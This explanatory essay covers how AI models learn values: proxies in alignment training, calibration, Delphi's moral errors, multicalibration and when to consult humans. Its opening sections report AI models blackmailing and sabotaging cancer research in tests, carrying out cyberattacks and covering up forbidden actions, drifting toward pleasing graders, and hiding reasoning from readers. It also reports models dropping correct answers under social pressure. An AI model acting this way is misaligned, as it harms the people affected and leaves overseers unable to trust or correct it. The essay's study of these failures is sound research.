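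Some of Claude's earlier good conduct seems to have depended on proxies. At the time of the Claude 4 models, nearly all of Anthropic's training against harmful behaviour used ordinary chat, without the software tools that a model uses to act by itself. Training therefore paired good conduct with the chat format, much as it paired the coin with the end of the level. Kutasov and colleagues supplemented the same harmful requests with more varied instructions and descriptions of tools that were no use for the task. Models trained on this mixture improved faster on the dilemmas, even though they never had to use a tool.

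The model's name was another proxy. In a test that tempted Claude Sonnet 4 to sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and drew on the science fiction it had read about AI. To correct this, they trained it on documents about the constitution and on new stories about admirable AI characters. In one experiment this reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. But the model still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so it had not completely identified itself with the character in the documents.

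Kutasov and colleagues warn that their tests cover a limited number of scenarios. They also don't expect these methods to prevent a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. This limitation is serious because, in experiments by Højmark and colleagues, later stages of reinforcement learning moved OpenAI's o3 towards pleasing its grader.

### How well good conduct carries over

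Seven months after that encouraging report, another Anthropic researcher, Lindsey (2026), gave a gloomier assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey begins with practical worries, noting that Claude and other systems have carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up actions they knew were forbidden.

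Carlsmith is more hopeful, arguing that fairly simple training has produced good behaviour that extends reasonably well to inputs at least somewhat unlike those in training. He attributes this partly to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict human text, because it gives the model concepts such as honesty before anyone starts to shape its behaviour. He also complains that people who count every strange failure as evidence that alignment is hard seldom count the many ordinary successes as evidence that it is easy.

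He is right that successes count, but an assistant's repeated refusals to help with burglaries are weak evidence of which rule it learned, because nearly any candidate rule would produce them. The failures that Lindsey describes come disproportionately from unusual situations, where the rules lead to different behavior. Good conduct may carry over to most requests and still break down in settings that resemble the training less closely.

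Lindsey also reports that researchers may find it harder to tell which rule a model is using. Researchers often read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, so a reader may miss the step that matters. Lindsey's team is therefore putting more effort into inspecting a model's internal activity directly. That could help where nobody can think of a suitable test case, but someone must still work out what the activity represents before they can recognise a proxy in it.

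### Whether human-like similarity helps

Carlsmith's point about concepts suggests another way to improve projections. If learners come to share most of our concepts, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts, they should need fewer human judgments to learn what we value. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested whether learners need fewer judgments when their sense of similarity is more human-like.

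Researchers wrote short descriptions of 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and had people rate how moral each one was from 0 to 100. People also judged how similar the actions were. The researchers then gave a simple learning agent a fixed measure of similarity taken from one of a range of language models. For up to 1,000 rounds, the agent tried actions from a set of 25 and received their moral ratings as rewards. It then had to choose among the other 25 actions without feedback.

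Agents whose sense of similarity was closer to people's chose better actions in both phases, and took fewer actions that people had rated below 50. Wynn and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten different qualities, including honesty and fairness. The advantage held except for difficulty, where human-like similarity gave no clear advantage on unseen actions, perhaps because difficulty varies so much from person to person. The researchers also gave the agents a pointless goal, preferring actions according to the number of characters in their descriptions. Human similarity judgments were not the best guide for that task, so they don't make an agent better at everything.

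The mathematics is close to Quine's picture of induction, with a number for each degree of similarity. In the simplest case, there are two judged actions with scores y₁ and y₂, measured from the average, and the agent predicts the score of a new one:

predicted score = s(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + q)

Here s is the similarity of the new action to each of the judged ones, and q is their similarity to each other. Suppose that shoplifting and stealing sweets from a child both score 30 points below average, with q = 0.5, and that the new action is dodging a train fare, with s = 0.6. The agent predicts 24 points below average. If it underestimates s by 0.2, the prediction changes by 8 points, to 16 below average. If it underestimates q by 0.2, the prediction changes by less than 4. Wynn and colleagues also found in their experiment that mistakes about how new actions resemble judged ones do more harm than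 mistakes about how judged actions resemble each other. Unfortunately, we have the least opportunity to check how new actions resemble judged ones.

These results call for caution because the language models differed in more than their sense of similarity, and those with more human-like judgments may have been better models in general. Wynn and colleagues partly address this with a simulation in which they gradually corrupted an ideal set of similarities, and performance declined. Beyond a certain point, the agent would have done better to ignore similarity altogether. The learning task was also small, with only 25 actions to learn from, though the agent could try them many times. All the raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States.

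*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) compared image models that had to learn new categories from very few examples. The models whose representations were most like people's and those whose representations were least like people's both did well, while those in between did worst. Judging similarity differently from people may hurt a model less when it classifies photographs than when it learns values, because a photograph can contain useful patterns that people don't notice, while a moral rating comes from a person. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that each small step towards human-like concepts will improve a learner.

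A human sense of similarity also includes human prejudice. An agent with the same sense of similarity as the judges in *People v. Hall* would have learned very quickly to exclude Chinese witnesses.

### A chicken in disguise

A model may have the right concept and good values but still misjudge a case because of how someone describes it. According to an ancient anecdote, Plato defined a human being as a featherless biped, and Diogenes produced a plucked chicken in response. In 2026 Armstrong gave Claude Fable 5 a disguised version of the story, in which a scientist defines humans by their upright posture and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this individual is not a real human, being small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener objects that the individual fits the definition and that it would be wrong to exclude him. Armstrong asked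 who was correct.

The model's answer favoured the second listener, on the grounds that people vary in size, colouring and intelligence, so a definition that left out the small, the pale or the slow would be a bad one. The answer also mentioned the resemblance to the story about Plato and included a suggestion that the first listener should have fetched a plucked bird instead of grabbing his neighbour, but it didn't address the possibility that the neighbour might already be the equivalent of a plucked bird.

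Armstrong takes this as a sign that language models reason well about concepts once someone has supplied them, but don't keep checking whether the description fits the situation. The model applied a good value in refusing to accept that being small and stupid stops a person from being human, but it extended this refusal to a chicken because the wording had introduced the chicken as a person. Someone could exploit the same weakness in the other direction by dishonestly describing people as less than human.

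A single prompt can show that this mistake is possible, but not how common it is. A model that makes the mistake only 5% of the time could still make it the one time someone asks. The prompt also doesn't show that people would do better. "Fellow" usually means a person, as Armstrong admits, and many readers would picture a man being held by the neck. A fairer test would give many versions of the question to the model and to people who don't know the trick, changing one clue at a time. For instance, the "fellow" might become a "creature", or might flap and squawk when the listener grabs him. If people grew suspicious at clues that the model still overlooked, that would be evidence that people and the model extend the concept of a human being differently.

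## Why a calibrated learner still makes flagrant errors

Calibration is the usual standard for a model's confidence, but a perfectly calibrated learner can still make mistakes that any clerk would catch. Calibration therefore doesn't guarantee that a model about to mistake a chicken for a man will be unsure, so people may not know when to step in.

### What calibration requires

A learner is calibrated if its confidence agrees with how often it is right. For every level of confidence p:

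P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p

A calibrated learner is right in 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence, and in 60% of those it gives with 60% confidence. Weather forecasters have long used this standard. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid cites evidence that experienced forecasters meet it fairly well, but notes that calibration alone does not make a forecast good. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, anyone can be calibrated by announcing a 30% chance of rain every morning.

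Calibration differs from accuracy, which is the share of verdicts that are right. It also differs from the ability to separate easy cases from hard ones by giving more confidence to verdicts that turn out to be right. Here are three assistants that each judge 1,000 requests:

| Assistant | Confidence | Right verdicts | Accuracy | Calibrated? | Separates easy from hard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
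| A | 80% on all 1,000 | 800 | 80% | yes | no |
| B | 100% on 600, 50% on 400 | 600 and 200 | 80% | yes | yes |
| C | 99% on all 1,000 | 950 | 95% | no | no |

Assistant C makes the fewest mistakes, but B is the easiest to supervise, because all 200 of its errors are among the 400 verdicts it gave with 50% confidence.

### Which errors are flagrant

A flagrant error is a verdict that almost any competent person would immediately recognise as wrong, whether or not it does harm. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that were asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Some recommended walking because the distance is short, although the car has to be there to be washed. This error is flagrant but harmless. An assistant that confuses two patients with the same name and date of birth could do great harm, but its error would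 not be flagrant because it would be hard to notice.

Approving a request on the basis of a forged consent form is an error. The error is flagrant if the forger has misspelt the patient's name, but not if the forgery would fool an experienced reviewer.

### A hundred forged forms

The hospital receives 10,000 requests with a form on file. In 9,900 of them, the form is genuine and the staff would disclose the record. The other 100 forms are clumsy forgeries, and the patients have not consented. An assistant that follows the form rule, which is to disclose whenever there is a form, approves all 10,000 requests with 99% confidence. It is right 9,900 times, so it is perfectly calibrated, even though a clerk would have caught all 100 of its errors.

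A second assistant examines the signatures and refuses all 100 forgeries, but it also refuses 100 genuine requests from patients whose handwriting changed after a stroke. It too is right 9,900 times, so it is perfectly calibrated if it gives every verdict with 99% confidence. However, a careful clerk might make the same errors. Both assistants get the same result on a calibration test, because calibration limits how many errors a learner makes at each level of confidence, but not which cases it gets wrong.

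The first assistant's errors all occur on forged forms because it relies on a proxy. Its 1% error rate is an average of 0% for genuine forms and 100% for forged ones. Anyone who knows what the form is for can see the difference between the two groups, but the form rule treats them alike.

### When the mix of cases changes

The 99% figure is correct only while 1% of the forms are forgeries. If people learn that the assistant accepts any form, more of them may forge one. If forgeries reach 20%, the assistant will still approve every request with 99% confidence but will be right only 80% of the time, making 2,000 errors in 10,000 requests instead of 100. Its confidence doesn't fall because it depends only on whether a request includes a form, and every request does.

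The hospital could compare the assistant's recent verdicts with the truth and lower its confidence from 99% to 80%. The assistant would then be perfectly calibrated again. But 80% is still well above half, so it might keep approving every forgery, and its confidence in genuine requests would also drop to 80%.

Searching for the best option can concentrate errors even if the mix of cases stays the same. Imagine an agent that compares 100 options, each with an independent 1% chance of an error in its rating that wrongly puts it at the top. The probability that at least one option has such an error is:

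1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An agent that takes the highest-rated option will therefore choose wrongly about 63% of the time, even though only 1% of the ratings contain such errors. With 500 options, it chooses wrongly over 99% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If all the ratings depended on a single fact, they might all be wrong together or not at all, and the risk would stay at 1% however many options the agent compared. Real cases probably lie in between. But an agent that generates its own options can also look for ones that exploit a weakness in the ratings, as the agent in Armstrong's game did when it learned to blow up the humans. Such a search makes a bad choice more likely than chance alone would.

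### Calibration within groups

One remedy is to require calibration within many groups of cases as well as overall. Computer scientists call this multicalibration, and Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018 as a standard of fairness. For a chosen collection of groups, which may overlap, it requires that for every group S and every level of confidence p:

P(correct | stated confidence = p, and the case is in S) = p

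In practice, the requirement allows a small margin of error. The forecaster who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day passes the overall test, but would fail a test restricted to days that follow a rainy day if rainy days tend to cluster.

If the hospital checks the group "forms that misspell the patient's name", the assistant with the form rule fails, because its confidence there is 99% and its accuracy is zero. But the hospital might instead check each department and each day of the week. If the forgeries are spread evenly across those groups, the assistant is right 99% of the time in each one and passes every test. The top choices of an agent that compares 100 options would also be a useful group to check, since only about 37% of them are sound.

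Checking every possible group would require verdicts on every kind of request, since each kind is a group by itself, and that would leave nothing to project. Someone therefore has to choose the groups, and choosing a group means choosing a predicate, which raises Goodman's problem in a new form. The hospital could check endless groups like "requests with gronsent" without finding the forgeries. Multicalibration prevents flagrant errors only if it covers the groups that people find salient.

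*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies the method to language models and can group prompts by topic. If medicine is one of the topics, the predicted scores are reliable on average across medical questions. They may still be unreliable for a narrower group that nobody listed, such as questions that rest on a forged prescription.

A group also has to be visible to the learner. If the record shows only that a form is on file, the assistant cannot give forged and genuine forms different levels of confidence. It could lower its confidence for both, but that would not tell the staff which forms to check. A clerk holding the paper has the missing information. Alur, Raghavan and Shah, in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look for such groups, where no algorithm of a chosen type has much power to predict the outcome, and test whether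 people's judgments help there. In their study of chest X-rays for signs of a collapsed lung, the algorithms did at least as well as physicians on average. Yet physicians' judgments could improve the predictions for a group of nearly 30% of patients, which the method could identify in advance.

### Grouping cases by human confidence

People are sure about flagrant errors, even if nobody can list the features of these errors in advance, so it makes sense to group cases by how confident a person is. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez recommend the same grouping while trying to explain why people find it hard to use calibrated confidence when they also have their own opinion.

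As a small example of the difficulty, suppose a clerk forms an opinion on 200 requests, and the assistant then estimates the probability that each one deserves disclosure. The table shows how many deserved it.

| Assistant's probability | Clerk doubtful | Clerk fairly sure it deserves disclosure | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 60 of 100 |
| 80% | 8 of 20 | 72 of 80 | 80 of 100 |

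The assistant is calibrated overall. But among the requests that the clerk doubts, 50% of those rated 60% deserve disclosure, while only 40% of those rated 80% do. A clerk who reasonably trusts higher ratings more would make mistakes on these requests. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that in infinitely many situations, confidence is perfectly calibrated but nobody who trusts higher numbers more can make the best possible decisions. Calibrating the assistant separately at each level of the person's confidence removes the conflict. In their data from human experts on four tasks, people made better decisions on the tasks where the assistant's confidence was well aligned with their own.

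In the forged-forms example, the clerk is certain that 100 requests should be refused. Grouping those requests separately shows that the assistant's 99% confidence in approving them is miscalibrated, even if nobody thought of forgery beforehand. But a clerk must look at the requests first, so the hospital still has to decide when asking is worth the clerk's time.

### Whether an ideal reasoner would be unsure

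Even a well-designed assistant might make these errors. Whether an ideal reasoner would lower its confidence on noticing that it had never seen a forged form depends on its prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to the various rules before it sees any verdicts.

A theorem of Dawid's seems to favour the objection. It concerns a forecaster whose probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, and who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast. Anyone may pick out a set of days on which to test this forecaster, provided that they choose each day before knowing its outcome. Let pₖ be the proportion of forecast events that have occurred on the chosen days up to day k, and πₖ the average probability that the forecaster gave them. The forecaster must then be certain that, as the number of chosen days grows without limit:

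pₖ − πₖ → 0

Requests with forged forms could serve as such a test set. A coherent learner therefore expects to be calibrated on them too.

However, the theorem describes what the forecaster expects, which may not happen. The statistician Joseph Kadane pointed out in a reply that someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent. An assistant that is certain of the date rule is coherent too. Dawid also gives conditions under which a forecaster will actually be calibrated in the long run. Roughly, the prior must cover a range of models that includes the true one, without ruling out any part of that range, and the data must make it possible to identify the true model.

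Even a prior that includes the truth may be no help with the first forged form. Take a learner that considers only the consent rule, with prior probability c, and the form rule, with prior probability f. Both rules fit all 1,000 of the original verdicts, so those verdicts leave the ratio between c and f unchanged. The learner's confidence that a request with a forged form deserves disclosure is:

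f / (c + f)

If the two rules start out equally probable, this probability is 50%, and the learner is unsure, as the objection predicts. If the form rule starts out 99 times as probable as the other, perhaps because it is easier to check, the probability is 99%.

Giving every possible rule the same prior wouldn't help either, because the learner would then be unsure about even the most ordinary request. To be confident about ordinary requests and unsure about forged forms, a learner needs a prior that gives substantial weight to both the consent rule and the form rule, and very little to rules like the date rule. A learner with that prior already has much of the ability to tell projectible rules from gerrymandered ones.

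Feedback also matters. If the staff refuse the first forged form and the learner hears about it, the learner can rule out the form rule. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) argues that without such feedback, a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if it regards them as independent. The learner does not regard forged forms as independent, because it believes that either all of them deserve disclosure or none do. If it gives 50% to each of 100 forgeries before anyone reviews them, it can be sure that the actual frequency will be 0% or 100%, although 50% is a reasonable number to give.

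Dawid found his own theorem disturbing because a coherent forecaster seems to have to be certain of being calibrated, and no realistic forecaster is. He wondered whether a coherent forecaster could avoid the problem by considering its own past record, but Oakes proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) that this is impossible. Kadane was less troubled and thought it reasonable to expect calibration in the infinitely distant future. But he also noted that nobody could write down the full prior that the theorem assumes, because it would have to include every future discovery and how much each should count.

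Dawid's practical advice was to use any forecasting system tentatively and to change it when its predictions clearly conflict with reality. A hospital could follow this advice when dealing with forged forms if somebody finds out which forms were forged.

### Whether human errors look flagrant to a learner

Flagrant errors are defined by human standards, but some human errors might be just as obvious to a machine. An assistant with access to every scanned form could detect that two signatures from different years match exactly, which practically never happens when a person signs twice. A clerk who sees one form at a time would approve both.

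Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found many omissions and lapses in moral analyses by professional philosophers. The philosophers had written a checklist for each of a set of moral dilemmas, listing what a good analysis should cover, and language models had scored rather poorly against these checklists. But 44% of the checklists broke the project's rule that items should be general. When Zhu and Lazar rewrote those checklists to follow the rule, the models' scores rose by an average of 18.4 points.

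They also asked models to write checklists themselves. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. In another comparison of 100 dilemmas, which the researchers had chosen to favour the human side, lists by 11 models contained 5,748 points that the philosophers had left out, while the philosophers' lists contained 2,542 that the models had left out.

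A longer list does not show better judgment, though, because an adviser who mentions 30 considerations can still give the wrong one priority. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, covered 86% of the philosophers' points, about as many as the leading models, so the test may mostly reward listing everything that could be relevant.

The comparison between people and machines also depends on the type of verdict. Whether someone copied a signature is a question of fact, and a machine can be right about it when every clerk is wrong. In deciding whether to disclose the record, however, the learner is trying to extend people's own standards. If well-informed people reject its verdict after careful thought, there is much less reason to think the mistake is theirs. The learner could still identify a conflict between their verdict and others they hold, as a critic of *People v. Hall* might have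 done.

### Delphi

Delphi, an early attempt to learn morality from examples, became well known for its flagrant errors. The Allen Institute for AI put it on a public website in October 2021, where anyone could describe an action and get a moral verdict. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe training it on 1.7 million judgments that paid online workers made about everyday situations. On unseen examples from this collection, its verdicts were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, then the best-known language model.

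The score depended on how many classes the test used for verdicts. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports 80.4% when actions were sorted into good, bad and discretionary, and 94.5% when good and discretionary counted as one class.

Delphi could handle some subtle changes. It judged killing a bear to be wrong, killing one to save a child to be acceptable, and killing one to please a child to be wrong. But it also gave these verdicts, which Jiang and colleagues list among its failures:

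| Action | Delphi's verdict |
|---|---|
| Performing genocide | wrong |
| Performing genocide if it creates jobs | okay |
| Torturing a cat in secret | cruel |
| Torturing a cat if others don't see it | okay |
| Practising drums at 12:15pm | okay |
| Practising drums at 12:30pm | rude |

Jiang and colleagues suggest that harmless phrases which usually accompany good actions could reverse a verdict. Creating jobs is normally good, so the phrase "it creates jobs" helps predict approval in everyday situations, but it is only a proxy. The change at 12:30 looks more like a gerrymandered rule, although a few verdicts cannot show what rule Delphi was following.

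Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that the public quickly found such cases, easily getting racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts from Delphi's site, which added a disclaimer within days. Delphi also judged it acceptable to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but wasteful to spend $15 billion. Many visitors were presumably trying to make it fail, and they shared the worst answers, so the examples in circulation are poor evidence of how often it failed. Delphi eventually received over four million queries, so even a very small error rate would have produced thousands of bad verdicts to share.

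The 92.8% was no better a guide to what visitors would see. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that it is unclear how anyone could establish what a representative sample of moral situations would be, let alone that Delphi's training collection was one. The collection included matters that are hardly moral, such as drinking soy milk despite a soy allergy, and presumably very little about genocide as a way to create jobs. A test drawn from everyday situations will tend to miss the errors that people find most flagrant, because people seldom ask about or record cases where everyone already knows the answer.

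Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, acknowledge that Delphi sometimes made "mistakes that humans rarely make" and describe two successors. For one of these, Delphi+, they collected new human judgments on queries from the website, concentrating on topics where Delphi had gone wrong. As with multicalibration, someone had to choose which topics needed attention. They tested Delphi and Delphi+ on about 8,000 statements that a particular group of people has a particular human right. Delphi failed to agree with 1.3% of the statements and Delphi+ with 0.7%.

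The other successor, Delphi-Hybrid, breaks a description into parts, judges each part, applies general rules such as "do not kill", and selects the overall verdict that best fits these judgments. It can judge "mass genocide" separately from "achieve a greater good", so a pleasant phrase at the end is less likely to determine the verdict. This protects against errors that the rules cover, but the designers had to supply those rules.

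### Recent tests of judgment

Language models have improved greatly since Delphi, but some still make flagrant errors when a question draws attention away from the obvious point. Wu and colleagues wrote 1,145 questions that resemble the one about the car wash. In each, the task is impossible, but the question includes numbers and practical details that can lead a model to start calculating. For example, someone plans to carry water in a slotted spoon or to pay with a photograph of banknotes. Of 12 models available by mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, identifying the problem and declining to go along with the plan in 54.8% of the questions. Eight of the 12 did so in fewer than 30%.

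Wu and colleagues used a model's failures to select and sharpen the questions, so these figures do not show how often the models fail in everyday use. The failures are still informative because many did not come from ignorance. In 44% of the questions, GLM-5.1 recognised the problem but carried out the task anyway. Models that had failed could often supply the relevant fact when asked about it without the distracting task. The photograph of banknotes is similar to the forged form, since each looks like the item an institution requires but is not that item. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided 63.1% of traps of this type, and GPT-5.5 avoided 46.4%.

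Tests of whether irrelevant details affect models' moral judgments have had mixed results. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added emotionally charged but irrelevant text or pictures to moral questions, which sometimes shifted the models' verdicts by 30% or more. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) asked eight models to name the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases and found that irrelevant changes made little difference to the substance of their answers. Both results could be correct, since a model may identify the same considerations each time but weigh them differently. Stable answers may also be wrong, because a model that follows the form rule will name the form as morally relevant every time.

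In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) found that nine older models often abandoned correct moral answers under pressure, even when they had been confident in them. After a model answered correctly, the researchers told it that experts or most people favoured the other answer, without offering any argument. Among answers to which the model had given a probability above 90%, it abandoned 41.2% of the moral ones and 19.3% of the factual ones. The moral figure is hard to interpret because the models' initial moral answers were right only 50.3% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Many of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, which a model has little reason to defend.

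Most tests of moral competence do not look for flagrant errors. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that the tests mainly check whether models agree with people about carefully selected scenarios. Such a test can show a high rate of agreement, as Delphi's did, without showing how bad the disagreements are.

### How well calibrated current models are

The assistant in the forged-form example was perfectly calibrated, but real models often are not. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models tests ranging from science questions to logic puzzles. The models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right only 79% of the time. Like people, they tended to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones.

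In one test, researchers asked the models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die, and to state how likely the guess was to be close. The researchers calculated the true probability from official life tables. When a guess had to be within one year of the truth, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. Models trained to reason at length were much better calibrated than ordinary chat models. Their confidence typically differed from their accuracy by about 4 percentage points, compared with 15 for the chat models.

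Michael and colleagues still found that higher confidence usually went with higher accuracy. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested a narrower task, judging a writer's age. For five of six leading models, confidence gave no useful sign of which answers were right, or was even higher for wrong ones, though some models were consistently more confident overall than others. Part of the contrast may come from the choice of questions, since confidence can track the obvious differences in difficulty in a mix of easy and hard tests, and a single difficult task lacks those differences.

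The same paper cites research suggesting that training on worked examples tends to produce calibrated confidence, whereas training a model to maximise a reward makes it overconfident. If so, reinforcement learning from human feedback may make a model's confidence a less reliable guide to which of its verdicts people should check. A hospital that reviewed only verdicts with less than 90% confidence might then have its clerks check nearly all of one model's verdicts and hardly any of another's, without catching more of the forged forms.

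## When to consult a human about a new case

A learner can be most confident about the cases it gets wrong, so the hospital can't rely on the assistant's confidence alone to decide which requests a clerk should see. The hospital has to work out where a clerk would help, and whether that help is worth the clerk's time.

### What a second way of grouping adds

A clerk who is no more accurate than the assistant can still be useful if the clerk makes different mistakes. The assistant with the form rule treats genuine and forged forms as one group, with equal confidence about all of them. A clerk who looks at the signatures groups the same requests differently, and their disagreements show where the assistant may be wrong. A second assistant with the same training would probably group the requests as the first does, so its agreement would be only weak evidence that the first is right.

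Alur and colleagues make this exact for groups of cases that no algorithm of a chosen type can tell apart. Let Y be 1 if a request deserves disclosure and 0 if it does not, and let H be the clerk's verdict in the same form. Predicting from the clerk's verdict within such a group then beats the best algorithm's average squared error, apart from a small allowance for approximation, by at least:

4 Cov(Y, H)²

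Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose half the requests in a group deserve disclosure and the algorithm can't tell which. Its best prediction is 50% for each request, which gives a squared error of 0.25. If the clerk is right about 80% of the requests that deserve disclosure and 80% of those that don't, the covariance between the clerk's verdicts and the correct answers is 0.15, and using the verdicts lowers the error to 0.16. If the verdicts are unrelated to the correct answers, the method gives them no weight.

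In their study of 500 chest X-rays, all eight algorithms predicted a collapsed lung for the same 148 patients. The reported rates imply that 42 of them did not have one. One radiologist recognised 18 of those 42 but missed a collapse in 17 of the other 106, and so was right about 107 patients, compared with 106 for the algorithms. Letting the radiologist decide these cases would therefore have barely improved accuracy. The radiologist's opinion was still informative, because about half of the patients the radiologist cleared had no collapsed lung, compared with 28% of the whole group. That would be a good reason to examine the cleared patients again. The standard of truth was a majority vote of five other radiologists, so the comparison may overstate human accuracy.

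Human judgment can also help where an algorithm is more accurate overall. Volunteers looked at photographs of teams that had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed which had succeeded. The best-performing set of volunteers was right 67.3% of the time, and an algorithm was right 72.2% of the time. But among photographs that the algorithm scored roughly the same, the volunteers' guesses still helped predict the outcome.

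Alur and colleagues assume that cases keep coming from the same source. Their method could therefore show how useful a clerk is for judging forged forms only after someone had detected some forgeries.

### The cost of asking and of not asking

Let p be the probability that the learner's verdict is wrong, L the loss from a wrong verdict and c the cost of asking. If the person who answers is always right, the learner should ask whenever:

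pL > c

In other words, it should ask when p is greater than c/L. *PACT* (2026), which trains robots to decide when to interrupt the people they work with, uses this ratio as the threshold in one of its methods.

Suppose the hospital receives 10,000 requests and the assistant would get 100 of them wrong. Each wrong verdict counts as a loss of 1,000, and each question to a clerk counts as a loss of 1. The hospital also has a method of flagging suspicious requests. It flags 200 requests (2%), including 90 of the 100 that the assistant would get wrong.

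| Policy | Total cost if clerks never err | Total cost if clerks err once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Ask about all 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Ask about the flagged 200 | 10,200 | about 10,400 |

With clerks who never err, asking about everything is slightly cheaper than using the flag. The flag misses 10 errors among 9,800 requests, so an unflagged request has about a 0.102% chance of being wrong. Checking it saves 1.02 on average and costs 1. But if clerks err once in 1,000 requests, the check only reduces the risk of a wrong verdict from 0.102% to 0.1%, which is not worth the cost. If h is the human error rate, the rule becomes:

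(p − h)L > c

This lower total depends almost entirely on how many errors the flag catches. If it marked 200 requests at random, it would catch about two of the errors, and the total would be 98,200 even if the clerks made no mistakes. If the clerks err once in 1,000, a flag that marks 200 requests has to catch at least 81 of the 100 errors for the total to be lower than it would be from asking about every request.

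The assistant with the form rule can't provide such a flag. It is 99% confident about every request, so by its own estimate p is 1% and pL is 10, and under the consultation rule it should ask about all 10,000. This is sound for a learner in its position, because its calibrated confidence can be used to estimate the average value of asking but not to choose which requests to ask about. A flag that identified those requests would have to separate the forged forms from the rest, which requires a well-chosen predicate, such as "the signature differs from last year's" rather than "the request arrived on a Tuesday". The hospital needs some reason to expect the first predicate to work better before it has seen the errors.

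We also can't assume that a model will sensibly weigh the downsides of consulting a human. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) found that models asked for help even when doing so was certain to lower their score.

### Confidence as a flag

A learner's confidence can still help show when to consult a human if the learner tends to be less sure when it is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI system and paid online raters check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The system judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and the raters' majority verdict was correct for 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the system's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the system only 60.5%. Using the raters' verdicts on those 280 sentences and the system's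 on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%.

These figures imply that the system made about 236 errors, about 111 of them in the 280 flagged sentences. Flagging 15% of the sentences therefore caught a little under half of the errors. That is far better than chance, but raters would not have seen the other 125 or so errors, because the system was fairly confident about them.

The hospital also has to decide what to ask. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes deferral, in which an AI agent hands over the decision, from clarification, in which it asks a question and keeps control. It recommends asking users when their intention is ambiguous, but not when the agent merely lacks a fact that they may not know either. A clerk can probably explain whether a daughter may consent for an unconscious father, but the assistant should look up the father's date of birth itself.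 If the agent waits to ask, it may find out whether it needs help, but it may also do something irreversible first, such as emailing the record.

### Asking which rule was meant

To ask a good question, the learner has to know what is unclear. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* illustrates this with a fable about a network trained to find tanks in photographs of a forest. The photographer had taken all the pictures with tanks on sunny days and all the others on cloudy days, so the network only learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. A person looking through the pictures might have noticed that the labels fitted tanks, sunshine and brightness equally well, and asked which one the trainers meant.

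The obvious way to automate this, having the learner ask about borderline cases of its current rule, can fail badly. The network in the fable might generate meaningless patterns of medium brightness and ask whether they were tanks. Its users would keep answering no, and it would conclude that only very bright pictures count as tanks. Similarly, an assistant with the form rule might ask whether a torn or coffee-stained form counts as being on file. The staff could answer hundreds of such questions without mentioning consent.

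A better method is to find a second rule that fits the same judgments, then ask about a case on which the two rules disagree. Arbital suggests retraining the learner while preventing it from using the concept it found, to see whether it finds a substantially different one. An assistant that could no longer use "a form is on file" might discover "the patient agreed", and could then ask about a patient who agreed by telephone. If the cases are well chosen, each answer can eliminate half of the remaining rules, so three questions may be enough to choose among eight.

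But the list must include the rule that people meant, and the learner's inductive bias determines which rules it lists.

One commenter on the article suggests that a moderately sophisticated system could already predict what people would answer about the pictures, so the difficulty is making it care about the answer. Another replies that we can't assume that ability in a system that is still learning what a "user" is, or what a user wants. The first commenter's point seems stronger for today's language models, which learn a great deal about people before anyone trains their behaviour, than for a system that starts from nothing.

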